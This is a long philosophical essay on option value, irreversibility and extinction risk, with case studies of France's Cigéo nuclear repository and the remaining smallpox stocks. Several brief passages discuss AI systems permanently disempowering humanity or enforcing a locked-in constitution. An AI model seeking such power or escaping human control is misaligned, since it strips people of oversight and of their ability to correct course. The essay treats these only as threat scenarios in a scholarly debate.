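Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives little reason to prioritize survival. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, accepted very large differences in value in Tremlett's symposium. He expected a spacefaring humanity to achieve about 0.0001 percent of what is possible, because our descendants will mostly want more humans and Earthly things. On his figures, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of making the best use of 1 percent of the universe would be worth a hundred times as much as avoiding extinction. If only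 valorium matters, ordinary survival is close to a catastrophe.

The hypothesis can therefore increase the extinction risk worth accepting to keep options open. In the toy model, a mistaken settlement was worth 0.2 and the break-even risk was about 19 percent if later people had an even chance of correcting the mistake. If a mistaken settlement is worth only 0.001, the break-even risk rises to about 25 percent. Keeping options open still matters when every future is worth close to 0 or close to 1, because it gives people a chance to move from the low group to the high one.

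### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Futures could also fall between the two clusters if different groups controlled different parts of space. Suppose that groups who would make valorium held 30 percent of all resources and everyone else wasted theirs. The future would be worth about 30 percent of the maximum, and an arrangement that cut the first groups' share to 28.5 percent would make the future 5 percent worse. MacAskill and Assadi add that individuals may divide their budgets between selfish and moral uses.

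Defenders of maxipok could reply that a division among thousands of groups would make all futures alike, because differences between territories would average out. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This argument holds if each group's values are independent of the others', but an early treaty or a dominant culture could shift many groups' values in the same direction.

Uncertainty about all these questions is another reason to doubt Dichotomy. If we give some credence to theories on which futures fall into two clusters, and some to theories on which they vary smoothly, the average distribution has some probability between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument may fail, because the theories with two clusters might also have the most at stake, and would then dominate the average. Whether they do depends on how we compare amounts of value between moral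 theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. One method is to assume that every theory assigns the same value to some small familiar harm, such as a stubbed toe. The best possible futures are then far better if extremity of the best is true. But a theory on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than ordinary goods would have even more at stake, and a theory on which it is ten billion times better would have more still. Unless our credence falls very steeply as the multiplier rises, the more extreme theories always dominate, and the expected value of the best futures has no finite limit. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as a reason to distrust the method.

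### Whether anything short of extinction lasts

Persistence scepticism is the view that the effects of every event except the extinction of human-originating civilization eventually fade, including those of world wars and global dictatorships. A sceptic would reject the stipulation in the Strong World Government case that the loss lasts forever. Mogensen came close to this view in Tremlett's symposium, where he said that extinction is permanent but the effects of attempts to improve values or institutions are much more likely to fade unless some event locks them in.

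MacAskill and Assadi point out that persistence scepticism would justify survival maximization rather than maxipok. If no tyranny is permanent, a tyranny cannot be an existential catastrophe, and the only existential catastrophe left to prevent is the end of civilization.

The danger that the survival-first side cites would then be much smaller. In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill estimated a chance below 1 percent that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He reasoned that an AI that disempowered humanity would still settle space, and that another intelligent species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed us. Mogensen doubts the second point because he thinks it reasonably plausible that evolution would not produce a technological culture again. MacAskill also estimated a chance above 50 percent of an event that meaningfully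 affects the long-term value of civilization. The two figures are hard to compare, since such an event might change the future's value by only 1 percent, whereas extinction would destroy nearly all of it.

MacAskill and Assadi describe two mechanisms that could make such effects last. The first is a constitution that AI systems enforce. People could write it and use advanced AI to uphold it, or the AI systems could set up their own government with fixed goals. Human regimes decay partly because their officials die and successors want different things, whereas digital officials could be restored from backups. The second is using a short period of power to gain a longer one. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive in that time and make his rule permanent.

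The other mechanism is the first allocation of space resources. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because it is hard to hit a target across light-years. Defenders could also surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defense is that much easier, even a far richer rival could not take a system by force, and whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely. Forethought notes that territory could still change hands through trade.

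Neither mechanism is certain to work. An AI that enforced a constitution would keep facing situations that nobody had imagined when writing it, and over millions of years its interpretations might drift even if its goals did not. The claim about star systems is untested, because it concerns wars fought with technology that does not yet exist. The space mechanism also fixes only who owns what, so a society could remain free to change within its own territory. In the symposium, MacAskill thought lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said that he had not thought about it much and that the answer might depend on the meaning of "lock-in".

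### When flexibility would be worth almost nothing

A survival-first rule gives the right answer in the Strong World Government case if any of three things is true. The new government's subjects or rulers might converge on a near-best society despite the lock-in. Value might have a low ceiling, with few other beings in the universe and a negligible chance of vast suffering. Or the government might not last.

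If one of these is true, the 5 percent loss almost disappears. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that at least one is true, and that about as much is at stake either way. The expected loss is then 1 percent of the future's value, which equals the extinction risk in the example. She should accept the government only if she is more than 80 percent sure. If refusing added only a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, she would need to be 98 percent sure.

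She does not need to be sure of any one of them, so it is not enough for critics to show that each is doubtful. If she gave each a 30 percent chance and thought them independent, she would be about 66 percent confident that at least one was true. The largest added risk worth accepting would then be about 1.7 percent, so she should still refuse. If she gave each a 42 percent chance, she should accept.

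## Whether survival by itself keeps the options open

People who put survival first can also value flexibility. They can argue that preventing extinction is the best way to preserve it, because extinction closes every option, while survivors can still change their institutions or aims, or even decide not to carry on. If they are right, survival and flexibility conflict only in unusual cases such as the Strong World Government.

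### Surviving now and deciding later

Bostrom gave a version of this argument in his 2013 paper on maxipok. He wrote that if we are deeply uncertain about what to aim for, it is very valuable to preserve our ability to recognize what is good and steer towards it, so we must prevent any existential catastrophe. In 2014 MacAskill added that a surviving humanity can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its population.

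MacAskill's point should matter most to people who doubt that the human future will be good. Some of them fear that a civilization spread across many star systems would contain more suffering than happiness, so they might see no reason to prevent extinction. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and extinction is worth 0. If nobody can change course later, surviving is also worth 0 on average. But if later people find out which future they face and can stop in time, surviving is worth 50, because they will keep the good future and end the bad one. Even if the odds are nine to one against a good future, surviving is then worth 10. A pessimist would therefore have a reason to prevent extinction too.

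### Able and motivated

Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from his master's thesis, restates Bostrom's argument in steps:

1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, it has great option value to preserve our power to see what is good and act on it.
3. So preserving that power has great option value.
4. Preventing extinction preserves that power.
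5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

Bostrom's conclusion covered every existential catastrophe, including permanent tyranny, but Rozendal examines only the claim about extinction. Preventing extinction may keep people alive without protecting their power to choose, whereas preventing a permanent tyranny protects that power almost by definition.

Rozendal accepts that human civilization meets two of the usual conditions for high option value, since we are unsure how good its influence will be and could not bring it back. But someone must also be able to use new information to make a choice, and he thinks the argument is weakest on this condition.

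He asks whether later people would be able to change course, and whether they would be motivated to if the future looked bad. Ability includes the power to coordinate and to alter the physical world. The table gives the four combinations.

| | Able to change course | Unable to change course |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated to change course | Option value, but the future is probably good | No option value, and the future may be bad |
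| Not motivated to change course | No option value, and the future may be bad | No option value, and the future may be bad |

The option has value only if people are both motivated and able to use it. The people resisting Greaves's secret dictatorship lack the ability, and the immortal dictator whom MacAskill and Assadi describe lacks the motivation. Rozendal argues that people who had both would be unlikely to face a bad future, because a humanity wise enough to recognize a terrible future and coordinated enough to prevent it would probably have avoided the path that led there.

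Rozendal criticizes premise 2, but his reasoning also counts against premise 4. If survivors lack either the ability or the motivation to act on what is good, preventing extinction has not preserved their power to do so, and premise 4 is false. If they have both, premise 4 is true, but they probably have little to correct, so premise 2 overstates the value of that power.

He accepts that a small option value remains. A wise and powerful humanity might have good reason to think dying out would be best, though it would also have to lack any way to improve its future instead. A small group of altruists might be able to end a terrible future without making things worse, but a small group could also end one that was going very well.

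### The chance that matters

The relevant chance is the chance that people could stop a bad future, which may be far below the average for all futures. People who accept Rozendal's table could still reply that humanity has a fair chance of being both able and motivated, but that reply is much weaker than it sounds for this reason.

technicalities (2019), in *The option value of civilization*, shared a letter whose writer compared the worth of humanity's future to the payoff of a financial option. A commenter called Kit objected that the letter never established where the option came from. Kit thought that a plausible source was the control future generations might have over whether the world continues, and proposed a simple formula for the value of surviving:

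P(good) × G × P(continue | good) − P(bad) × B × P(continue | bad).

G and B measure how good or bad the future would be, and P(continue | bad) is the probability that people let a bad future go on. Suppose again that good and bad futures are equally likely and are worth 100 and −100. If people are able and motivated to stop half of the bad futures and never stop a good one, surviving is worth 50 − 25 = 25.

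Now suppose that people still have the ability and motivation in half of all futures, but in 95 percent of the good ones and only 5 percent of the bad ones. Surviving is then worth 50 − 47.5 = 2.5. Humanity is as competent on average as before, but the option has lost nine tenths of its value. If there is also a 5 percent chance that some group will end a good future, the value of surviving falls to zero.

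We already defined c as the probability that later people would correct a settlement, given that it was a mistake. Rozendal's argument suggests that c is lower than we would guess from how sensible people usually are. If so, the added catastrophe risk worth accepting for flexibility is lower too.

The chance is even lower if most of the worlds that a safety measure saves are badly run, as in Forethought's example. *Which World Gets Saved*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the value of preventing extinction depends on which worlds we save.

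### Where critics expect the worst futures to come from

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz analyse the option to refrain from settling space. They focus on this option because they think nearly all the expected good or harm in humanity's future lies in space, where most future beings would live.

Later people would use the option well only if they could judge better than we can whether settling space would be good. They would also have to act on that judgement despite strong economic incentives to expand, and coordinate well enough that no group set out on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe these conditions as thresholds, meaning that a little moral or scientific progress would not create any option value. And people who met every condition would probably settle space in a fairly good way if they went ahead.

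They illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. Someone is unsure whether, after ideal reflection, she would care mainly about preventing harm or would also value creating good things. She is equally unsure whether the people running the future will share the values she would then hold or be indifferent to them. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of settling space in each.

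| What she would value after reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing harm | −100 | −10, or 0 if they refrain |
| Preventing harm and creating good | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the average is −3.75. With it, good people refrain from settlement in the one case where they would do harm, which raises the average by 2.5, to −1.25. If indifferent people also refrained, the average would rise by another 26.25, but they have no reason to.

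Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option's value under uncertainty. When the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. If that interval described a bell curve centred on zero, a perfectly used option would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times as much. They still conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider. This is partly because they expect later people's values to overlap with ours much more often than oppose them, and partly because another civilization, with values further from ours, might settle space if humans did not.

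Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* is written for people whose main moral concern is preventing bad things, especially suffering. Some effective altruists had argued that these people should still make preventing extinction a top priority, because later generations could work out the right moral view and then refrain from settling space. Gloor replies that this plan would protect their concerns in "precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful altruists are already in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control.

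*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (Oswald-Drummond 2023) collects several statements of this objection. One, by Anthony DiGiovanni, identifies two such points of no return. People might begin settling other star systems before they have reflected together for long enough, and the distances between them could then make it very hard to agree on anything. Or AI systems might permanently disempower humans. In both cases, people could survive for millions of years after losing the option to stop.

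Oswald-Drummond asks why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and coordinate to end it. He argues only that some resources should go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance, since we cannot rely on later people to do it. He does not recommend raising the risk of extinction.

### How much of the option survives the objection

Gloor thinks critics can take the objection too far and gives some reasons why preventing extinction still has option value. One concerns the long reflection, a proposed safe period in which humanity works out its aims before taking irreversible steps. He argues that some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after this period, and that people would need to be there to reduce it.

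Later people will also know more, and a discovery could change which dangers seem most serious. They might learn that the universe already contains a great deal of suffering that only an advanced civilization could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate how much this possibility matters to someone who cares only about reducing harm. They assume a 20 percent chance that it is true, that a quarter of altruistic spending would then go towards relieving the suffering, and that people will spend forty times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. On these assumptions, survivors would prevent about twice as much harm as they deliberately caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat this as an upper bound, partly because there might not be enough suffering for people to spend that much on relieving it.

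Gloor's remaining reason in favour of survival is that if many people eventually decide that creating happiness matters a great deal, they will probably create a lot of it. The future would then be worth more by that standard than it seems now, while we are still uncertain. Overall, he thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not enough to make it a top priority for someone with only a small credence, such as 1 percent, in moral views that emphasize creating good.

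The size of the option value therefore depends on why a person doubts the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz contrast someone who does not know which moral view is right with someone who doubts that later people will be altruistic. If the first person trusts later generations, she has a strong reason to let them decide, since they may resolve her uncertainty. Waiting does not relieve the second person's doubt, because the people she distrusts would make the decision.

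Rozendal's table also leaves out ignorance. A well-coordinated, well-meaning society could still make a large mistake because nobody yet has the relevant evidence. It might spread wild animals to other planets and only later discover that most of their lives contain more suffering than happiness. Such a society would be able and motivated to correct this serious mistake. The objection is strongest for futures that are terrible because cruel or indifferent people run them, and much weaker for honest mistakes. Neither Rozendal nor Oswald-Drummond estimates how much of the expected harm comes from each.

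### Which options, and whose

A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post complained about the title. People had begun to use "the option value argument" to mean only the argument for preventing extinction, and the commenter worried that readers would remember the post as a claim that trying to keep options open is never worthwhile.

The complaint is fair, because Oswald-Drummond objects only that survival is not enough. If anything, this strengthens the case for protecting freedoms as well as lives. Suppose a permanent world government saved humanity from bioterrorists but left its subjects unable to change anything important. Its defenders could hardly appeal to the option value of survival, because most survivors would not have the options.

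Another commenter thought that reducing the risk of bad lock-ins, unlike reducing the risk of extinction, was good however we expect the future to turn out. Oswald-Drummond replied that there are exceptions, since a bad lock-in might prevent something worse. For example, a mediocre but stable government could keep a cruel one from taking power.

A third commenter pointed out that open options include bad ones, such as losing control and ending up in the worst possible future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value can be negative if it includes every later change of strategy, as it was for the town whose council might take a bribe. But they think the option to refrain from settling space is very unlikely to do harm, because it would do so only if later people refrained for moral reasons in exactly the cases where we would want them to go ahead.

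It also matters whose values will guide the choice. One commenter on the post argued that keeping options open works best when the person who keeps them open will also choose among them, and doubted that humanity would choose as the commenter would. In the commenter's view, even a free and reflective humanity might accept terrible suffering for the sake of great happiness, or approve of very harsh punishment. The commenter compared this to an AI that cares only about making paperclips and reflects on whether they should be green or blue, which would not reassure anyone else.

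This worry is greatest for people with unusual values, but they do not need later generations to agree with them completely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of someone who cares about only one kind of good, while later people care equally about that and two others. She might still get more of what she wants by leaving the decision to them, because they will know so much more.

### One life and many generations

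*The Option Value of Life* (Burri 2019) examines a case in which the person who keeps an option is also the one who can use it. A patient learns that she has an incurable, progressive disease. There is a 90 percent chance that her remaining years will be full of pain, and a 10 percent chance that she will have few symptoms and enjoy those years. Burri assigns her life an overall value of 500 if it ends now, 400 if she lives through the painful years, and 600 if she lives through the good ones.

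If the patient treats the decision as now or never, staying alive seems to be a mistake, since its expected value is 420. But if she will find out how the disease develops and could then choose an assisted death, the expected value of staying alive is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600 = 510. Staying alive is then better, provided that waiting does not make her worse off by more than 10. As with the valley and the reservoir, the gain comes from being able to decide after learning more.

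In an appendix, Burri derives a "good news principle" from a simple model. On this principle, the patient should stay alive if the possible good news, multiplied by its probability, outweighs her suffering while she waits. The severity of the possible bad news doesn't matter, because she can escape it. Burri also cites Dixit and Pindyck's remark that people in despair tend to "project the bleak present into an equally bleak future", ignoring uncertainty. Pessimists about humanity may make the same mistake.

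The good news principle fails for humanity, however, because humanity may not be able to escape bad news. With Burri's odds and values, but with the chance of escape uncertain, surviving is better than extinction by

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 × (1 − s),

where s is the probability that people would stop a bad future before it did any harm. This is positive only if s is above about 89 percent. If good and bad futures were equally likely, any chance of stopping would be enough. So the more pessimistic someone is about the future, the more she has to trust later people before the option gives her a reason to prevent extinction.

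Burri acknowledges that even a single person cannot always control the downside of staying alive. She imagines someone who is confident that he will betray his best friend if he lives, and who thinks the betrayal would ruin his life beyond repair. Being able to end his life afterward would not help, because the harm would already be done. His position resembles that of a civilization that passes a point of no return before it understands what it has done.

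Burri's patient can rely on her later self because that person will feel the pain, care about escaping it and have the authority to decide. None of this is guaranteed for humanity. People who keep the species alive today leave the decision to others, and those in charge may be comfortable while somebody else suffers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most future beings might be powerless, such as farmed animals or digital minds that people create to do work. Those beings would have the strongest reason to change course but could not make that decision.

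Another of Burri's cases is closer to humanity's position, because other people decide for the patient. Doctors ask a family whether to start life-sustaining treatment for a relative in a coma who will probably wake, if at all, to a life not worth living. If euthanasia will be available later, Burri thinks starting is most likely in the patient's interest, as long as he is not in pain. If it won't be, treatment may condemn him to that life, and it may be better not to start. A pessimist about humanity's future could similarly find survival more attractive if people first set up a reliable way to halt space settlement. But the family knows the patient and wants what is best for him, whereas the beings with most to lose from a bad future may have nobody like that in power.

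## Rules that protect options without calculating their expected value

The value of humanity's options depends on how likely later people are to correct mistakes, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. Some economists, philosophers and lawyers therefore prefer rules that protect against irreversible loss directly. Under such a rule, a government would protect an endangered plant without first estimating what it might one day be worth, unless someone gave a strong enough reason not to.

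A rule that protects options without calculating their expected value has to specify which losses trigger it, or it would forbid everything. It also has to specify what may override it and what people should do when every available choice risks an irreversible loss.

### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced the safe minimum standard in his work on conservation. He observed that some resources, such as animal species, renew themselves as long as enough of them remain. Below a certain point they enter a "critical zone", where recovery is physically impossible or extremely expensive. The standard is to keep resources out of that zone. He argued that this usually costs little if people act in time, while the losses they avoid are often large, though hard to estimate.

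*Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) simplified the rule to avoiding extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. Bishop treats the limit on cost as a question of how to share benefits and burdens fairly between generations, not as an estimate of what the species is worth. For example, a cost that wealthy taxpayers should bear might be unacceptable if it fell on poor farmers who needed the land to feed themselves. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, present the standard as a safety-first alternative to choosing by benefits and costs.

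In 1973 the United States adopted a stricter rule for federal projects. Under the Endangered Species Act, a threat to a listed species could stop a project whatever its benefits, and the act had no procedure for exempting one. Senator Jake Garn of Utah complained that there were enough obscure plants and animals to guarantee that nothing would ever happen again. After the rule blocked the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter, Congress created an exemption procedure in 1978. The committee in charge refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it in 1979.

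Bishop originally based the standard on game theory. He treated nature as an opponent and recommended the choice whose worst possible loss is smallest, a rule called minimax loss. Ready and Bishop later showed in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* that this foundation fails, because two equally plausible games give opposite answers. For example, suppose that protecting a plant costs 10 and that a disease would cost 100 without a cure.

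| Choice | Losses if the plant is a cure but the disease may never come | Losses if the disease will come but the plant may not be a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the plant | 10 either way | 10 if it is a cure, 110 if not |
| Let the plant die out | 100 if the disease comes, 0 if not | 100 either way |

When only the disease is uncertain, the worst loss is 10 with protection and 100 without it, so minimizing the worst loss means protecting the plant. When only the cure is uncertain, the worst loss with protection rises to 110, against 100 without it, so the same rule means allowing extinction. Ready and Bishop find the standard intuitively appealing but conclude that game theory cannot justify it.

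A related rule, minimax regret, does better in this example. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. In both games, protecting the plant carries a regret of at most 10, while letting it die out carries a regret of up to 90, so the rule favours protection. But it ignores probability. It would recommend paying up to 50 to protect the plant even if the chance of it proving useful were one in a million, which would make the expected benefit only 0.0001.

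The standard also gives little guidance when both choices are irreversible. If saving one species means losing another, the standard applies to both. Bishop's override can settle the conflict only if we count one loss as a social cost of preventing the other, and that requires comparing the two losses after all.

### Keeping options open, and owing them to somebody

The political theorist Robert Goodin, who wrote about nuclear waste in *Uncertainty as an excuse for cheating our children* (1978), uses a principle of keeping options open in his work on nuclear power. When people could later back out of one course but not another, the principle favours the one they could leave. A country without nuclear reactors can usually build them later, but one that builds them produces waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years, whatever its citizens come to think of the decision.

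This principle makes uncertainty a reason for caution. If engineers do not know how buried waste will behave in ten thousand years, that is a reason to make sure people can retrieve it. But an instruction to keep options open sets no limit on cost, so anyone who uses it needs other principles to decide when to override it. It also gives no clear answer if a country without reactors would burn coal instead, because the carbon dioxide would last for centuries too. We would have to judge which course leaves people with better options, and counting the options cannot settle that.

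In *The Planetary Trust*, the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss (1984) bases the protection of options on the legal concept of a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. She argues that each generation may use the planet but also holds it in trust for later generations. In her view, each must preserve the diversity of the resource base and leave the planet in no worse condition than it found it. She later set out three principles, which the National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) lists as conservation of options, of quality and of access.

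Weiss's duty is less strict than the "preservationist model" described in United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, in which people now alive use up nothing and alter nothing significantly. Her duty applies to decisions that narrow the diversity of the whole resource base, so a generation could empty one oil field as long as its successors still had a comparably wide range of resources.

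Weiss's principles can conflict with the needs of people alive now. The National Academies give the example of a poor community that can get drinking water only by pumping an aquifer faster than rain refills it. If the aquifer does not refill at all, every litre pumped is an irreversible loss to later people. If the community does not pump, some of its members may fall ill or die, which is also irreversible. The report states that people need to develop ways of reconciling the two claims, but the principle of conserving options does not provide one. Unlike Bishop's rule, though, it does identify who would have a complaint if we used up the water.

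### Paying to wait

The precautionary principle is the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent harm. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) notes that some statements of the principle mention irreversibility explicitly. One example is the 1992 Rio Declaration, which refers to "serious or irreversible damage". Sunstein's own, more specific version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, is that people should pay a premium to freeze the status quo and keep their flexibility while they gather new information.

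Sunstein's principle applies when a decision risks an irreversible loss and people can expect to learn something useful by waiting. It can be overridden if the premium for keeping the option open is too high, since Sunstein claims only that paying for the option makes sense in many settings. This makes his principle the closest of the four to quasi-option value. He thinks American law already reflects this idea implicitly, including in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to report any irreversible commitment of resources that a major project would involve.

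When both choices are irreversible, Sunstein would weigh the losses on each side, as he does for climate policy. But people first have to agree on what counts as the status quo. In MacAskill and Assadi's bioweapons example, preserving the status quo could mean keeping national governments as they are, which leaves the risk of extinction in place. It could also mean preserving humanity's current freedom from extinction, which might require a world government.

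### Why France wants to keep its nuclear repository reversible

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste about 500 metres underground, in a layer of clay in the east of the country, in a project called Cigéo. The law, as Parliament passed it in 2016, defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository or to reconsider earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. This includes being able to take waste packages back out, and it also covers decisions about design and what to bury.

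According to *Making Nuclear Waste Governable*, by Andra, the agency that manages the country's radioactive waste, a 1991 law mentioned both reversible and irreversible disposal as possibilities. After fifteen years of research, Andra showed in 2005 that a repository could remain reversible for at least a hundred years. In a public debate later that year, reversibility became a major condition for people to accept deep disposal, and a 2006 law made it a principle of governance. The hundred-year figure therefore matches both what engineers had shown they could do and what citizens demanded.

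The 2016 law requires Andra to build the repository in stages, with reviews of its reversibility at least every five years. Operation must begin with a pilot phase, during which workers must be able to retrieve every package easily and must carry out test retrievals. The government's authorization must require reversibility for at least a hundred years, and only Parliament can authorize final closure, by passing a law.

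In 2023 the environmental association Meuse nature environnement and others argued that a century was too short, because the law would prevent later generations from reversing the decision after that, even though leaks could do irreparable damage to water supplies. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023), a ruling by France's constitutional court, held that when Parliament adopts measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, it must make sure that choices meant to meet present needs do not compromise later generations' ability to meet theirs, and must preserve those generations' freedom of choice in this respect. The court accepted that the repository could do such harm, but upheld the law because of its safeguards and because Parliament had wanted to protect health and the environment and to avoid leaving only later generations with the burden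 of managing the waste.

The court therefore treated freedom of choice as something the constitution protects, but let Parliament weigh it against safety. It also declined to look for a better solution than burial, as long as burial was not plainly unsuitable given current knowledge. A later Parliament could change the hundred-year minimum, which comes from an ordinary law, but the constitutional duty would still limit what Parliament could do.

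Critics doubt that the promised reversibility will exist in practice. A commission of inquiry into nuclear safety, quoted in Bure en Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*, concluded that reversibility seemed possible only in the first decades of operation. The commission also reported the view of France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, that retrieving the packages was technically unthinkable. If the critics are right, later generations will have a legal right to reconsider but little ability to act on it, much as the subjects of Greaves's secret dictatorship hope for a revolution that is no longer possible.

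As far as official records show, the repository has not yet been authorized. Andra applied in January 2023. According to a record from the 2025–26 session of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French Parliament, the safety authority had recently adopted its opinion on the application and the national evaluation commission had adopted its report.

### Why other countries want to seal theirs sooner

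A sealed repository protects people without their help, whereas an open one needs ventilation, pumping and guards. If war or economic collapse led people to abandon an open site, water could enter through the shafts and thieves could reach the waste. Engineers in Finland and Sweden therefore plan to place spent fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay, and backfill each tunnel once it is full, so that the barriers start working early. Keeping a repository open is harder still in salt, which slowly flows under pressure and closes around the waste.

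The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, links reversibility (the ability to reverse a decision) and retrievability (the ability to recover radioactive waste) to the goal of preserving options for future generations. Its scale of retrievability starts with packages in storage and moves through sealed cells and sealed sections to a closed repository. At each step, recovering the waste becomes harder and more expensive, while safety depends less on people. Because the option is lost gradually, a country can decide how quickly to give it up.

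Sealing a nuclear waste repository need not end retrieval. Germany's 2017 law on choosing a repository site requires operators to be able to retrieve waste while the repository is open, and requires provision for recovering it for 500 years after closure. Recovery after closure depends on strong containers and good records, so the tunnels need not stay open. France asks for easier access than this, but for only a century.

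The longer a repository stays open, the greater the danger to later people. Suppose, for illustration, that society has a one in a thousand chance each year of abandoning an open site. The chance of abandonment is then about 10 percent over a hundred years and about 26 percent over three hundred. Geologists may learn most of what they hope to learn about the rock in the first few decades, so each further century of openness probably brings less new information at the same risk. On these assumptions, the French environmental groups' request for reversibility beyond a century would be hard to defend on safety grounds, though it might still make sense to someone who thinks later people have a right to decide.

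Taebi and Kloosterman describe a conflict between two duties to future generations, the duty not to foreclose their options and the duty not to impose undue burdens on them. They discuss this conflict in connection with reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent fuel so that part of it can be used again. Reprocessing brings long-term benefits but creates extra short-term risks, which raises the question of whether people alive today should accept more danger to leave their descendants with less. A repository raises the same question, because workers who retrieve packages, or who maintain tunnels that might otherwise be sealed, face risks on behalf of others.

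The four rules lead to different choices about the waste. Goodin's principle favours keeping it within reach. Of Weiss's principles, conserving options favours access, while conserving quality favours sealing if sealing makes a leak less likely. The safe minimum standard, extended from species to groundwater, favours whichever design is least likely to poison an aquifer, even if that means giving up access. Sunstein's principle favours paying to wait, but waiting leaves the waste in surface stores, which nobody regards as safe over thousands of years. The French compromise of building in stages and delaying closure fits Sunstein's principle best, provided that engineers learn something from the pilot phase that could change the plan.

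### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The Assembly is the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO) and consists of its member states. Two laboratories, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other a government laboratory in Russia, still hold official stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox.

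The WHO set 1993 as the date for destroying the stocks of smallpox virus. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that it postponed the date under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which argued that scientists needed the virus for research in case the disease came back. In 2007 the World Health Assembly asked for a major review of that research, and it discussed the review in 2011. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that the Assembly then reaffirmed its earlier decisions that laboratories should destroy the stocks once they have finished the crucial research. It did not set a date. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a set of notes by a network of health campaigners, reports that member states were still discussing the stocks in 2024.

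Both sides say they are trying to prevent an irreversible loss. The United States and Russia want to keep the smallpox virus for science, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Their supporters argue that if the disease returned after the stocks were destroyed, researchers would no longer have the live virus to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits against. Such research has had uses beyond smallpox. WHO officials noted in 2024 that many countries had deployed smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related disease.

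The other side worries that smallpox could escape from a laboratory. The last person known to have died of the disease, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 at a medical school in Birmingham, England, where a laboratory was studying the virus. Most people alive today have no immunity, because routine vaccination stopped decades ago. An escape could undo eradication. Doctors with modern vaccines might be able to contain an outbreak, but any deaths would be irreversible.

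Destroying the stocks may now be less final than either side once assumed. Scientists published the complete genetic sequence of variola in the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-ordered pieces of DNA. If a well-equipped laboratory could rebuild smallpox, destroying the stocks would set research back less, because scientists could recreate the virus in an emergency. It would also improve safety less, because a hostile group could do the same. The main reason to destroy the stocks would then be the danger of an accident at the two laboratories, and the main reason to keep them would be the time that rebuilding them would take.

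Delay is attractive because the Assembly can keep the virus now and still destroy it next year, but could not as easily recover it once destroyed. Sunstein's principle supports delay as long as research continues to produce information that bears on the decision. But each postponement adds another year in which the virus could escape. If the chance of an escape that causes an outbreak were one in ten thousand per year, the total risk over the 33 years since 1993 would be about 0.3 percent. That might be acceptable in return for better vaccines, but repeating the same choice for three centuries would raise the risk to about 3 percent.

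The Assembly also has a weak stopping rule. Scientists can nearly always think of another useful experiment, and the countries that judge whether the research is complete include the two that hold the virus. A rule that lets people delay whenever there is more to learn can therefore make the delay permanent without anyone openly deciding to. French law guards against the opposite risk, closure without an open decision, by requiring regular reviews and a vote of Parliament first.

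The other rules do not settle whether to destroy the remaining smallpox stocks either. Read literally, the safe minimum standard would protect variola, the smallpox virus, from extinction unless the social cost of keeping it were unacceptably large. Few people want a rule that protects smallpox, so supporters of the standard would probably limit it to species that might be useful. That limit would require estimating value, which the rule was meant to avoid. Goodin's principle favours keeping the stocks, because people could destroy them later. Weiss might treat the virus as part of what we hold in trust for future generations, but those generations could reasonably prefer not to inherit it.

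### Whether these rules are more than a high price

In any single decision, a rule with a cost override works much like a price. Suppose protecting a species costs C, and the species has probability q of turning out to be worth B. Someone who maximizes expected value protects it if qB is greater than C. A regulator who follows Bishop protects it if C is below some limit T. The two make the same choice whenever T equals qB.

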